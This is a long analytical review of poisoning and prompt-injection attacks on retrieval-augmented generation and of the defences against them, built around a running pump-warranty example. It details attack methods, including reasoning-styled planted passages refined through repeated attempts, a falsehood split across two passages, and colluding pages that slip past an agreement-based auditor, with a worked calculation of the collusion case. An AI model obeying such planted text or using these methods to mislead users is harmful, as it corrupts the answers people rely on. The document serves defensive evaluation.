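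Making models larger doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, the Cordon-MAS team (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which documents, some of them misleading, accumulate over several turns before the user asks for a recommendation. The share of dangerous final recommendations rose with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 94% at 32 billion. Telling the model it was allowed to express uncertainty cut the rate by nearly half at 7 billion parameters but by only 7% at 32 billion.

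The absolute numbers are unreliable because the automated judges overstated danger two- to fourfold compared with human graders, the largest model had a different judge from the others, and there were only six scenarios. The human graders did confirm the direction of the trend. Among answers that acknowledged the contradiction, the share that recommended something dangerous rose from 33% to 91% as the models grew. The study is evidence against waiting for bigger models, but it provides little evidence about reasoning models because it tested only instruction-tuned models without training in long reasoning.

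*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) does not test a reasoning model either, but it shows how false passages change the kind of mistakes a model makes. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B first answered 100 questions about common misconceptions from memory. They then answered each question again with three passages, and Yigit-Sert counted how often they abandoned a correct first answer.

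| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

GPT-4o lost 57% of its correct answers in the bottom row, but it lost 38% in the top row, where every passage came from Wikipedia. False content therefore accounts for at most 19 points of the 57%. Many of the Wikipedia passages were probably irrelevant.

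Yigit-Sert also rated how assertive each wrong answer sounded, from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three clean ones. Since the scale ends at 2, its errors were mostly hedged with clean passages and mostly definite with false ones. The 19 points therefore understate the harm from the false passages, which led to the silent errors that the isolation side worries about.

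### What deliberation does for commands and for false statements

Some evidence favours models that think longer. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) cites earlier simulations of social influence in which reasoning models went along with a mistaken majority only 3.13% of the time, less often than other models. This is encouraging because several planted pages may agree with one another. The paper also cites less encouraging work, in which models given false premises lost between 10% and 72% of their accuracy on questions they knew the answer to, and explicit instructions to correct the error worked less than half the time.

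Agents that run code offer a closer parallel. In one experiment in *SINGED* (2026), agents had to choose among candidate pieces of code, one of which was counterfeit. They ran the counterfeit in 132 of 323 cases, but in only 54 when told to deliberate first and 24 when told to compare all the candidates. In every failure in the original condition, the agent had already opened the counterfeit with the decisive evidence in view, so reading the evidence was not enough. Deliberation helped less when the evidence was deeper in the code, and the evidence against a pump page would be deeper still if it appeared only on another site.

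*AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for poisoned passages. It tested several kinds of planted document on two seven-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version of Qwen trained to reason using outputs from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Each attack planted one document per question for 100 MS MARCO questions. The table counts only questions for which the search returned the planted document.

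| Planted document | Ordinary model misled | Reasoning model misled |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence false answer | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| Plain command | 34.3% | 25.3% |
| Command to disregard the other passages | 68.4% | 33.7% |
| False passage in the style of PoisonedRAG | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| False passage laid out as reasoning | 71.6% | 75.7% |
| The same, revised after failed attempts | 79.1% | 81.3% |

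Reasoning halved the success rate of the strongest command. Against the PoisonedRAG passage it made a difference of seven points, which could easily be chance with about 100 questions. It made no difference against false passages that were themselves laid out as reasoning. The two models also differ in more than their reasoning training, so the result on commands is only suggestive. The pattern is plausible, though, because a command to ignore everything else looks out of place in a document about pumps, and a model that reasons has a good chance of spotting it. A false warranty period doesn't look out of place there, so longer reasoning doesn't help the model detect it.

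*PIPES* (2026) gives a similar example from tool-using agents. Two planted texts changed the same merchant-controlled field and led the agent to the same action, but only the text phrased as an explicit instruction was blocked.

Schlichtkrull's test of 19 models is consistent with this, as the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did little better than average when they had nothing to check the false documents against. A reasoning model can check a false statement only against the other passages and what it already knows. As with ReliableRAG's scoring model, that knowledge is little help with an obscure pump, and if the search returned only the planted page, there are no other passages to compare.

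Even when the documents contained commands, the reasoning model followed them a third of the time. That might be tolerable when the worst outcome is a wrong answer, but not when the assistant can send money, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. So a reasoning model that reads the documents and also has tools is a poor replacement for Willison's separation.

### Attacks written for reasoning models

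In their main experiment, Song and colleagues attacked larger reasoning models. Their attack plants one document per question, written to resemble how the target model works through evidence. When an attempt fails, a second model reads the target's response and revises the document, up to three times. The table shows the share of 100 questions per set on which the target gave the attacker's answer, before and after the revisions.

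| Target model | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% → 67% | 28% → 66% | 39% → 75% |
| Qwen3 | 40% → 71% | 34% → 74% | 47% → 80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 29% → 59% | 21% → 52% | 39% → 71% |

(The 59% for GLM-4.5 doesn't fit the paper's own formula. The search returned the document for 92% of questions and the document then misled the model on 56.5% of those, which makes 52%.)

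One planted page among five passages misled reasoning models on at least half of the questions, and usually on about 70%. This is the most direct evidence against letting a reasoning model read raw documents with no other safeguard.

The attacker in this experiment has unusual advantages. They can put a document in the collection, see whether the search returns it, read the target's reasoning as well as its answer, and try again. Roughly half of the attack's success comes from these revisions. Many commercial services show users only a summary of the reasoning or none of it, which would leave an attacker less to imitate. Fact-checkers pose the same dilemma, as He and colleagues found, because explanations meant for the user also guided the attacker. The documents also tend to work less well on models they weren't tuned for. When Song and colleagues moved them from one model to another, success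 fell in 15 of the 18 combinations of models and question sets. *DenialRAG* similarly found that the strongest attack varied with the target model. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read the document should do worse than the table suggests, but may still succeed often enough.

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) exploits the model's ability to reason. It splits the falsehood across two passages, neither of which contains it. For the pump, one page might state that a different pump has a 10-year warranty, and another that both pumps are sold on the same terms. A filter that inspects one passage at a time finds nothing linking the pump to 10 years. The model combines the two passages and reaches the false conclusion by valid steps.

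Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates above 80% across three question sets and three models. On Natural Questions, their attack succeeded 72.3% of the time even against a filter that looks for passages drawing abnormal amounts of the model's attention, compared with at most 16.7% for earlier poisoning attacks. It remained effective when genuine passages outnumbered the planted ones four to one. Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models were more vulnerable, in tests ranging from 7 billion to about a trillion parameters, and they conclude that better reasoning makes this kind of poisoning more effective.

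That conclusion goes a little too far, because a model's size is different from how long it reasons. Longer reasoning might also cover why anyone would publish a page saying that two unrelated pumps share a warranty. But the result shows a problem that more reasoning won't necessarily fix, since each step in the argument is valid and only the premises are false.

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that isolates the documents from one another so that the model can't combine them. They report that it works, but it should have the same difficulty as Yu and colleagues' pipeline with honest questions that span several documents, such as where the pump's designer was born. Fact records don't solve this problem for an extract-then-decide pipeline either. If both planted statements reach the table as separate rows, a decider that can answer the honest question about the designer can also be led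 to answer "10 years".

The models in Song and colleagues' main experiment date from 2025, and newer ones may resist poisoned passages better. Nobody appears to have published a test of such passages on the leading reasoning models of autumn 2026. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would show whether Ghassabi or Yu and colleagues are right, either. It would give one strong reasoning model the same attacked and clean questions twice, once with the passages themselves and once with only the extracted records.

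## Whether extraction removes the attacker's influence or passes it on

In an extract-then-decide pipeline, the extractor reads the whole planted page, though the decider never sees it. Four things can go wrong during extraction, and a fixed schema, which limits a record to certain fields and values, reliably prevents only the last.

| What the extractor does | Pump example | Does a fixed schema prevent it? |
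|---|---|---|
| Records a falsehood faithfully | The planted page claims 10 years, and so does its record | No, because the record is well formed |
| Invents or distorts a fact | The manual gives 2 years, but its record has 10 | Only if the wrong value is outside the permitted range |
| Omits an honest fact | The manual produces no record | No, but requiring a row for every passage makes the gap visible |
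| Copies the attacker's text | The value field contains a remark about "current terms", or a command | Yes, if every field accepts only numbers or fixed choices |

Checking each record against its passage would catch many distortions, but not a false claim that was recorded accurately. Omissions are harder to notice. If a planted command made the extractor skip both honest pages, the decider would receive only "10 years", with nothing to contradict it. The schema can also cause omissions. If the pump's 10-year warranty covers only the casing, a record with a single field for the number of years can't include that condition.

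An attacker can also write a falsehood so that it fits the schema. In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated poisoned documents from altered triples, which are false facts in roughly the form an extractor produces. An extractor could probably turn those documents back into false records easily, but they tested the attack only on ordinary RAG, where accuracy on HotpotQA fell by nearly 21% with one retriever and by 2% to 4% with the others.

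Yu and colleagues tested Cordon-MAS against a similar attack, in which the planted claims imitated honest fact records. The Auditor passed 31.5% of these claims, compared with about 14% of the false records in the standard attack.

### Cordon-MAS without its checks

Yu and colleagues also ran their pipeline with one component missing. Averaged over five question sets and two random seeds, the attack success rate was 6% with the full pipeline, 29% without the Gate and 41% without the Auditor. In all three versions, the Synthesizer received records and no raw text.

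Undefended RAG averaged 27.5% in the main experiment. The table compares that experiment with the component tests on the only seed with undefended figures for every question set.

| Question set | Undefended RAG | Full pipeline | Without the Gate | Without the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 62% | 2% | 32% | 54% |
| FiQA | 18% | 8% | 38% | 56% |
| Natural Questions | 8% | 4% | 24% | 26% |
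| MS MARCO | 21% | 4% | 18% | 28% |
| HotpotQA | 29% | 6% | 35% | 43% |
| Mean | 27.5% | 4.8% | 29.4% | 41.4% |

Without the Auditor, the isolated system did worse than undefended RAG on four of the five sets. On FiQA, the attack succeeded about three times as often.

The undefended column comes from different runs, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The full pipeline's results differ between the two experiments, and the undefended rate on SciFact is 62% here but only 43% in another comparison in the paper. The table shows no clear benefit from isolation without checking, at least against false content, but I wouldn't conclude from it that isolation makes a system easier to fool. Neither of the attacks that Yu and colleagues used relied on commands, which the split was originally designed to stop.

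Isolation could plausibly even do harm, because the published prompt forbids the Synthesizer to use its own knowledge. If a false record gets through, the Synthesizer has to work from it, even when the same model might have rejected the claim in an ordinary RAG system. In one of the paper's examples, a planted document makes a false claim about tracheids, a type of plant cell, and the undefended model still answers correctly from its own knowledge.

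Yu and colleagues, by contrast, call the Auditor the most critical component and the Gate an independent second layer, since removing either raised the attack success rate on every set. They argue that extraction removes persuasive wording, and that the audit works because an attacker with one document can't produce agreement among independent sources. They attribute the protection to controlling what each component sees, rather than to detection.

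That is hard to reconcile with the component tests, because the Auditor is a detector. The better argument for their position is that isolation enforces the detector's verdict, since the Synthesizer never receives the rejected records and so can't endorse them. When one model both judged the evidence and wrote the answer, it sometimes identified a contradiction and endorsed the false claim anyway. Isolation could therefore make a check much more effective even if it is useless without one. The component tests can't settle this, because none of them removed both the Auditor and the Gate, or kept the checks while giving the Synthesizer the passages.

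### When the Auditor let most false records through

Two other tests in the same paper come closer to a fair comparison, because the defended and undefended systems faced the same attack on the same sample of questions. In both tests, the Auditor certified most of the false records.

| SciFact test | False records certified | Undefended RAG | Cordon-MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger sample, standard attack | nearly all | 65.3% | 46.9% |
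| Planted documents framed as corrections | 64.1% | 62.0% | 60.0% |

The second attack, taken from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, planted five documents per question that presented the false claim as a recent correction. Extraction lowered the attack's success rate by only two percentage points, or one question out of 50. The drop should have been much larger if extraction protected a system by removing persuasive framing. The strengthened Auditor, which also checks whether a claim fits established knowledge, reduced the success rate to 26%.

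The 18-point improvement in the larger sample is too large to dismiss as chance, but the Gate was still running, so some of the improvement may have come from refusals.

Jiang and colleagues' ReliableRAG provides some evidence on the other side. Its triples-only version, which left out the credibility scores, kept most of the full system's advantage over ordinary RAG. But that version also selected triples and built chains from them, so the improvement may come more from better selection than from hiding the documents.

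### Few planted documents produced a record

A false claim can also fail because the extractor never records it. In the Cordon-MAS tests, the search returned an average of 151 planted documents per question set, but only 42 (28%) produced any record. The last column shows the successful attacks in the main experiment.

| Question set | Planted documents retrieved | Produced a record | Certified by the Auditor | Successful attacks |
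|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 238 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| FiQA | 134 | 33 | 12 | 2 |
| Natural Questions | 121 | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| MS MARCO | 42 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| HotpotQA | 218 | 102 | 16 | 0 |
| Mean | 151 | 42 | 7 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the low yield partly to the Extractor's design, which keeps only claims relevant to the question, and partly to possible extraction failures. They acknowledge that claims lost to such failures reduce measured attack success "for the wrong reason", and call their 2.1% a lower bound.

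If an attacker plants 100 documents and 28% of them yield a record, the Auditor receives 28 false records. It certified about 16% of false records overall (33 of 210), so it would certify between four and five of these. If the attacker wrote plainer text and all 100 documents yielded a record, the same Auditor would certify about 16, assuming it treated the extra records like the ones it has already seen.

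The larger SciFact sample suggests that this is a real risk. The Extractor produced 568 false records for about 100 questions, or nearly six per question. In the smaller sample, it produced 40 for 50 questions, or less than one per question. This difference may partly explain why attacks were so much more successful in the larger sample, along with the denser and more consistent poison that Yu and colleagues blame. The counts may not be fully comparable, since one planted document can yield several records. Still, the headline result on SciFact may be due in large part to an Extractor that happened to miss most of the attack.

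The paper doesn't report a yield for honest documents. If that yield is also around 28%, the Extractor discards most of what it reads, which would help explain why the pipeline declines so many clean questions. If it is much higher, the Extractor is filtering out false claims, even though it is prompted not to judge truth.

The last two columns of the table are also hard to reconcile. Three of the five successful attacks were on SciFact and MS MARCO, where the Auditor certified no false records. Without the Gate, the rate on SciFact was 32%, although by this count no false record should have reached the Synthesizer. The figures may come from different runs. Or the Extractor, which reads all the passages in one prompt, may have listed some planted claims under honest sources, so the count missed them. In that case, no later component could have detected the distortion. Yu and colleagues don't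 discuss the mismatch.

### Graph-based RAG

Graph-based RAG systems extract facts before anyone asks a question. During indexing, a language model reads each passage and writes down the entities it mentions, the relations between them and a short description of each. The system merges the results into a graph. When a user asks a question, the system looks up the relevant entries and adds their descriptions to the prompt. LightRAG, an open-source system of this kind, usually adds original passages too, so the model that writes the answer still reads the source text directly.

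*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) summarises earlier attacks on knowledge graphs. Wen and colleagues changed a few words of source text, which altered the graph enough to produce misleading answers. An attack by Liang and colleagues, which plants competing relations, succeeded 89.2% of the time. Labelling entries by credibility reduced this to 45.7%. Zhao and colleagues found that systems retrieved false triples for most attacked questions but adopted them in only about half of the answers.

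The thesis, dated November 2026, tests LightRAG on UK building guidance. The index held 850 passages, from which the system had extracted about 12,000 entities and 23,000 relations. Each of the 150 questions asked for a value the guidance specifies, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the attacker's value, contained none of the required values and wasn't a refusal. Each question was run three times, and the majority result counted.

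With five planted passages per question, an ordinary text attack in the style of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%). An attack aimed at the graph, which gave an entity a rival relation with a conflicting scope, succeeded on 22 (15%). The hypothesis registered before the experiment was that the graph attack would succeed more often. The correct value disappeared from about 60% of answers under the text attack and about half under the graph attack, so both did more damage than their success rates suggest.

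A run without the graph gives a rough idea of whether extraction helped. Using only the passages, LightRAG answered 53 of 75 attacked questions correctly. With the graph switched on, the same attack removed the correct value from 60% of answers, so at most 40% can have been right. The graph seems to have made things worse, but each question was asked only once in the run without it and, according to the thesis, the two runs aren't properly matched.

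### Poison that survived the removal of its source

The most useful result comes from the thesis's tests of every combination of three defences on the index poisoned by the graph attack. A source filter excluded passages from documents not on an approved list. A graph check removed relations that contradicted a table of authoritative values. An answer check withheld any answer that a separate model couldn't confirm from the cited evidence.

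| Defence | Attack success | Refused | Right, out of all attacked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| All three | 0% | about 80% | 16.7% |

The source filter did best by a wide margin. None of its 216 answers cited a planted passage, but five still gave the attacker's value. The thesis also reports a later run that captured the full prompt three times for each of two such questions. In all six prompts, the false claim appeared among the extracted descriptions but not among the passages. The filter had removed the poisoned text, but the claims extracted from it were already in the graph. Because LightRAG merges descriptions from several documents, these claims no longer showed which document they had come from.

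In another test, a genuine amendment to the guidance was missing from the approved list, so the filter blocked its passages. The extracted descriptions still included the new rules, just as they had included the false ones. The system answered 17 of 20 questions about the amendment correctly, compared with 3 of 20 when the amendment wasn't indexed.

Attack success was 15.7% when the prompt contained both the extracted poison and its original text, and 2.3% when it contained only the extracted poison. This gives isolation some support, but the filter removed only the planted passages and left the honest ones in the prompt, whereas a pipeline like Cordon-MAS withholds both. The prompts from two questions are also too few to show how often poison reaches the answering model through extraction. The study covers one system and one answering model.

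The graph check failed mainly because its schema was too narrow. It compared only numbers, while the attack changed the circumstances in which a rule applied. The table of authoritative values also covered only about half the questions.

A similar problem arises when an attacker presents a false value as an update. In a small separate test, He planted notices of invented amendments. All 18 answers repeated the false value and the claim that it had replaced the old one, often alongside the correct value. Some pipelines would remove such framing, as happened with "current terms" in the pump example. But if the schema includes a relation such as "supersedes", the extractor will record the claimed update as another fact.

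### SeCon-RAG checks facts but passes on the text

*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses extraction without isolation. A language model summarises each document as a set of entities, the relations between them and an intent. The system uses these summaries to decide which documents to keep, then gives the final model the text of the ones it keeps.

It filters documents both before and after retrieval. Before retrieval, it removes a document only if two tests both flag it. One test looks for documents that are suspiciously similar to one another, as planted texts often are. The other compares the relations extracted from a document with those from ten documents that the researchers had verified by hand. After retrieval, a model checks whether each remaining document fits the question, the other documents and the model's own knowledge, and discards those that don't.

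In the heaviest poisoning setting on HotpotQA, using Mistral-12B, attacks succeeded 98.2% of the time against ordinary RAG and 3.6% of the time against SeCon-RAG. In separate component tests of the same setting, the attack success rate was 8% against the full system, 25% without the pre-retrieval filter, and 56% without the post-retrieval filter.

A system that checked extracted facts but let the final model read raw text stopped most attacks, while Cordon-MAS without its Auditor kept raw text from the final model and stopped few, if any. This suggests that checking facts protects against false content more than withholding raw text does, but the comparison is tentative because the attacks, models and scoring all differed. Such differences can matter a lot. For example, TrustRAG let through 26% of attacks on average in Yu and colleagues' tests, but only 3.6% in this HotpotQA test.

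SeCon-RAG's success may also depend on the questions being familiar to the model. Ordinary RAG got under 1% of answers right in that setting, so the retrieved text must have been almost entirely misleading. SeCon-RAG got 75.7% right, and many of those answers probably came from what the model already knew. The model would have little such knowledge about an obscure pump.

### An experiment to separate isolation from checking

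A direct test would vary isolation and checking independently, using the same questions, planted documents and model throughout.

| What the decider reads | No check | Records audited first |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | Ordinary RAG | Passages whose records passed |
| Records | Isolation alone | Isolation and checking |

Extraction should run once for each question, so that every version uses the same records. The decider should have the same permission to use its own knowledge in all four versions, because a difference in the prompt could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of isolation.

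If S is the attack success rate, the benefit of isolation is

benefit without checking = S(passages, no check) − S(records, no check)

benefit with checking = S(passages, audited) − S(records, audited)

If both are close to zero, isolation adds little protection against false content. If only the second is large, isolation helps by making the audit binding, which would support the better argument for Yu and colleagues' position. Adding the Gate as a third on/off choice would give eight versions. The LightRAG thesis shows why researchers should test all the combinations. Its source filter raised the share of correct answers by 44 percentage points on its own, but by only 15 when the answer check was also running, so removing one component at a time could have misled researchers about either.

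The researchers would need to measure each version's attack success rate, answer rate, correctness on answered questions, and separate extraction yields for planted and honest documents. About 180 questions per version would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between 27.5% and 41.4%, but a five-point difference would need well over a thousand. They should also run the experiment separately with injected instructions, because isolation could be worthwhile against commands even if it did nothing to stop a false warranty.

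## Whether agreement between sources shows that a claim is true

Cordon-MAS gives a claim a lower risk score when other retrieved documents agree with it. Several defences that don't use fact records also rely on agreement, and some come with a mathematical guarantee. Agreement is good evidence when the documents come from people who worked separately. But an attacker who can plant one page can often plant several, and agreement among pages written by the same person is poor evidence.

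### RobustRAG: one vote per passage

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which later researchers routinely use for comparison. An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the passages at once, so one planted passage can affect how the model reads the rest. RobustRAG divides the passages into groups, by default one passage per group, and has the model answer the question from each group alone, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer.

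Counting the answers isn't straightforward, because a model may word the same answer in several ways. For short answers, RobustRAG extracts keywords and counts each keyword once per answer, so a planted passage gains nothing by repeating itself. It then drops every keyword whose count is below a threshold:

threshold = min(0.2 × n, 3)

Here n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and 0.2 and 3 are the default settings. The model answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without the passages. (For longer texts, another version adds up the probabilities that the groups give to each possible next word. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted passage can't change a total by more than 1.)

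Suppose a search for the pump's warranty returns ten passages, one of them planted, and treat each warranty period as a single keyword.

| Answer from the passage | Number of passages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 | Kept |
| 3 years (an outdated page) | 1 | Dropped |
| 10 years (planted) | 1 | Dropped |
| I don't know | 2 | Not counted |

Eight passages gave an answer, so the threshold is 1.6, and only "2 years" reaches the final prompt.

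The certificate proves that no other text in the planted passage would have worked better. The attacker could write infinitely many texts, but they can affect the count in only a few ways. None can remove any of the six answers for "2 years". A new value such as "10 years" can get only one answer, which is below the threshold. The attacker could support "3 years", which would raise its count to two and keep it on the list. Or the planted passage could produce "I don't know", which would only lower the threshold to 1.4. The final model can therefore receive only two lists, "2 years" alone or "2 years" with "3 years". If it answers correctly from both, the question counts as certified.

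A vote is enough to answer multiple-choice questions. If the leading answer among the remaining unpoisoned passages is ahead of the next by more than the number of planted passages, the attacker can't change the result.

With the default settings and ten passages, the threshold for keywords is at most 2. Two planted pages that both say "10 years" would put that figure on the keyword list. The final model receives the keywords in alphabetical order without their counts, so the list would not show that "2 years" had more support. A developer can raise the threshold to prevent this, but doing so also removes more keywords from unpoisoned pages.

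Xiang and colleagues tested the keyword version with Mistral-7B, a small model, on 100 questions about recent news from RealtimeQA. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, they could certify that the answer would be correct whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten passages. Real attacks did less damage than this worst case. With one text in the style of PoisonedRAG, the system answered 72% correctly, and the attack succeeded on 15% of the questions, compared with 80% for ordinary RAG.

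A certificate describes performance on a test set. To compute one, researchers need the correct answer and passages they know are not poisoned. An operator therefore can't use one to check whether today's answer about the pump is safe.

RobustRAG also needs the useful honest passages to outnumber the malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that otherwise even a person couldn't answer correctly from the passages alone. In their tests, certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious. Honest passages that don't answer the question, such as the two "I don't know" passages in the example, provide no protection.

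The case for extract-then-decide pipelines assumes that web search will return few malicious passages, because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. This is reasonable for a popular subject, but it can fail for one the attacker has invented. When the BBC's Thomas Germain published a page about a hot-dog championship he had made up, there were no accurate pages about it to outnumber his.

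### PRA-RAG: a majority of subsets

Generating RobustRAG's separate answers takes extra time. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a majority among the passages' embeddings before the model answers. It forms every possible subset of a fixed size from the retrieved passages and represents each subset as a list of numbers. It then finds the smallest ball that is centred on one subset and contains more than half of all the subsets. The model answers from the passages in that central subset, weighted by their relevance to the question.

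The guarantee requires more than half of the subsets to contain no planted passage. If K is the number of retrieved passages, ε the number of planted ones and n the size of each subset, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Ten passages form 45 pairs. With two planted passages, 28 pairs are entirely honest, which is a majority. With three, only 21 are. The condition therefore fails even though seven of the ten passages are honest, and larger subsets make it stricter still.

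On MS MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, Tan and colleagues report an attack success rate of 1% and 71% correct answers.

The guarantee limits how far the attacker can move the combined embedding, but it doesn't guarantee the answer. In Patil's tests of government-style passages, changing a figure hardly moved the embedding. The embedding of a pump page with "10 years" may be very close to that of one with "2 years", so a small movement could still change the answer.

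Tan and colleagues write that their limit holds even when honest and planted texts have very similar embeddings. However, their argument that the centre of the ball will lie among the honest subsets depends on the two kinds of text being geometrically separable. Such separation is least likely in the attacks that matter most here, in which a planted page resembles an honest one except for the false value.

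### MIRAGE: checking claims against one another

*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, July 2026) compares claims instead of whole passages. It is designed for questions that need long answers, such as a request for someone's biography. It works in four steps.

1. It splits the retrieved passages into sentences and treats each sentence as a claim.
2. It pairs claims from different passages that share enough words. A small language model then estimates whether one claim supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. The system also searches for evidence against the highest-ranked claims.
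3. It scores each claim mainly by how many others support it, with smaller contributions from the website's reputation and the search ranking. It then removes claims whose absence makes the remaining set more consistent.
4. It checks the proportion of contradictions among the remaining links and the number of different websites represented. If the set passes both checks, the final model receives only the remaining claims. Otherwise, the model answers from memory.

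This is close to an extract-then-decide pipeline, although the claims are original sentences and can carry an attacker's wording to the final model.

To test MIRAGE, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite unpoisoned passages to include factual errors. They scored the answers for factuality out of 100, checking each claim separately. When half of the passages contained errors, MIRAGE raised the average score from 53.9 to 83.4 with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, and from 41.7 to 71.9 with Llama 3.1 8B.

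When all the passages contained errors, GPT-4o-mini scored 39.9 with ordinary RAG, 78.0 with MIRAGE and 75.9 with no retrieval. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that most of the improvement in this setting comes from ignoring the retrieved text. That works when the model already knows the subject, such as a famous person's biography, but not for an obscure pump.

The test also favours the method because it fits an assumption that Eletter and colleagues make, which is that true claims recur across sources while false ones contradict each other. Their rewriting process introduces errors one passage at a time, so different passages will often contain different errors. If an attacker writes "10 years" on every planted page, those pages will not contradict each other. Counting websites helps only if the attacker publishes on few of them, and the false story about Google's ranking system had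 spread across several sites without any attacker.

Eletter and colleagues deliberately prevent one reputable source from outweighing broad disagreement among the others. This protects the system from a good website's occasional mistake. In the pump case, though, enough planted pages could outweigh the manufacturer.

### Three colluding pages

In collusion, an attacker plants several documents that support one another. To calculate the effect on Cordon-MAS, suppose the search returns two honest pages that say "2 years" and a varying number of planted pages that say "10 years". Each page yields one record with an influence of 0.8, and the Auditor certifies records with a risk of 0.45 or less.

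| Planted pages | Support for an honest record | Risk | Support for a planted record | Risk | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 2 | 0.40 | 0 of 2 | 0.80 | "2 years" |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.53 | 1 of 3 | 0.53 | No answer |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.60 | 2 of 4 | 0.40 | "10 years" |

With three planted pages, each false record agrees with two of the four records from other documents. Its support is 0.5 and its risk is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the Auditor certifies it. Each honest record agrees with only one of the other four. Its support is 0.25 and its risk is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the Auditor marks it as uncertain. The Synthesizer receives three matching false records and no honest ones.

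At that point, the audit makes the attack more effective. A model given all five pages might have detected that the manufacturer's manual gave a different figure, but the Auditor has removed that disagreement from the Synthesizer's input.

The published prompt tells the Auditor that support from "multiple independent sources" makes a claim more trustworthy. But the algorithm for comparing records checks only that they come from different documents, so three pages by the same author would pass.

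### Adaptive attacks on Cordon-MAS

Yu and colleagues tested collusion along with two other attacks designed for their own pipeline. In claim mimicry, the attacker plants claims that imitate honest records. In judge confusion, the attacker tries to mislead the Gate by adding some evidence against the false claim and stronger evidence for it.

| Attack | False claims that passed the Auditor | Gate returned ANSWERABLE | Passed the whole pipeline |
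|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 70.3% | 82.7% | 63.3% |
| Judge confusion | 57.3% | 68.7% | 32.7% |
| Claim mimicry | 31.5% | 58.0% | 16.7% |

Collusion was the strongest attack by a wide margin. Yu and colleagues call the figures in the last column "pipeline penetration" in one place and the share of queries certified elsewhere. The Synthesizer may not have endorsed the false claim in every query counted, so the column isn't an attack success rate.

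Yu and colleagues also estimate attack success rates under collusion of 8% on SciFact and 10% on Natural Questions, by scaling the audit results according to how often the standard attack had succeeded. That method assumes collusion makes little difference after the audit, which is doubtful because the Gate and the Synthesizer also receive claims that agree. The true figure could be much higher, since attacks succeeded 46.9% of the time in the larger SciFact sample, where planted documents tended to agree with one another. Yu and colleagues cite that result themselves when they discuss the damage from collusion.

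Yu and colleagues also report a result that seems more favourable. When they planted between one and five documents among the ten retrieved, attacks on Cordon-MAS succeeded on at most 2% of questions, compared with 39% to 98% for ordinary RAG. To save effort, they counted an attack as successful if the answer cited a planted document. The published prompt tells the Synthesizer to cite claims instead of documents, so this count may have missed some false answers. They say the count correlated closely with judged endorsement where they had both measures, but these results are hard to reconcile with those for collusion.

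Agreement between sources also helps the attack that presents five planted documents as corrections. On SciFact, the strengthened Auditor, which adds a plausibility check, certified 31.8% of the false records, about half as many as the original Auditor, but attacks still succeeded on 26% of questions. On Natural Questions, the attack success rate fell from 10% without a defence to zero, but the Gate also blocked half of the questions.

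The strengthened Auditor also treats agreement as a possible warning sign. If every claim supports a doubtful statement and nothing independent confirms it, each claim gets a risk of at least 0.6, which is too high for certification. This rule could also block a surprising discovery that every source reports correctly. It depends on the model recognising that a statement is doubtful, so it may miss a claim such as a 10-year pump warranty, which isn't very surprising.

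Yu and colleagues conclude that no signal within the retrieved documents can distinguish collusion from honest consensus when the attacker controls them all.

### One persuasive document against a vote

Two papers from August 2026 show how much the result depends on the number of planted documents. *DenialRAG* tests an attack that plants only one, which gives the false answer and argues that the correct one is wrong. The system retrieved five passages, so honest passages could still form a majority.

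The researchers compared RobustRAG with TrustRAG, which filters out passages that look suspicious or conflict with the model's knowledge. The table shows results averaged over six models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, with 100 questions per set.

| Question set | Undefended | TrustRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 78% | 42% | 14% |
| HotpotQA | 79% | 55% | 31% |
| MS MARCO | 71% | 35% | 10% |

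Answering from each document separately greatly reduced the advantage of persuasive writing, because a planted passage could corrupt only one answer, however convincing it was. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, five single-document attacks had success rates between 50% and 89% without a defence, and between 16% and 20% against RobustRAG.

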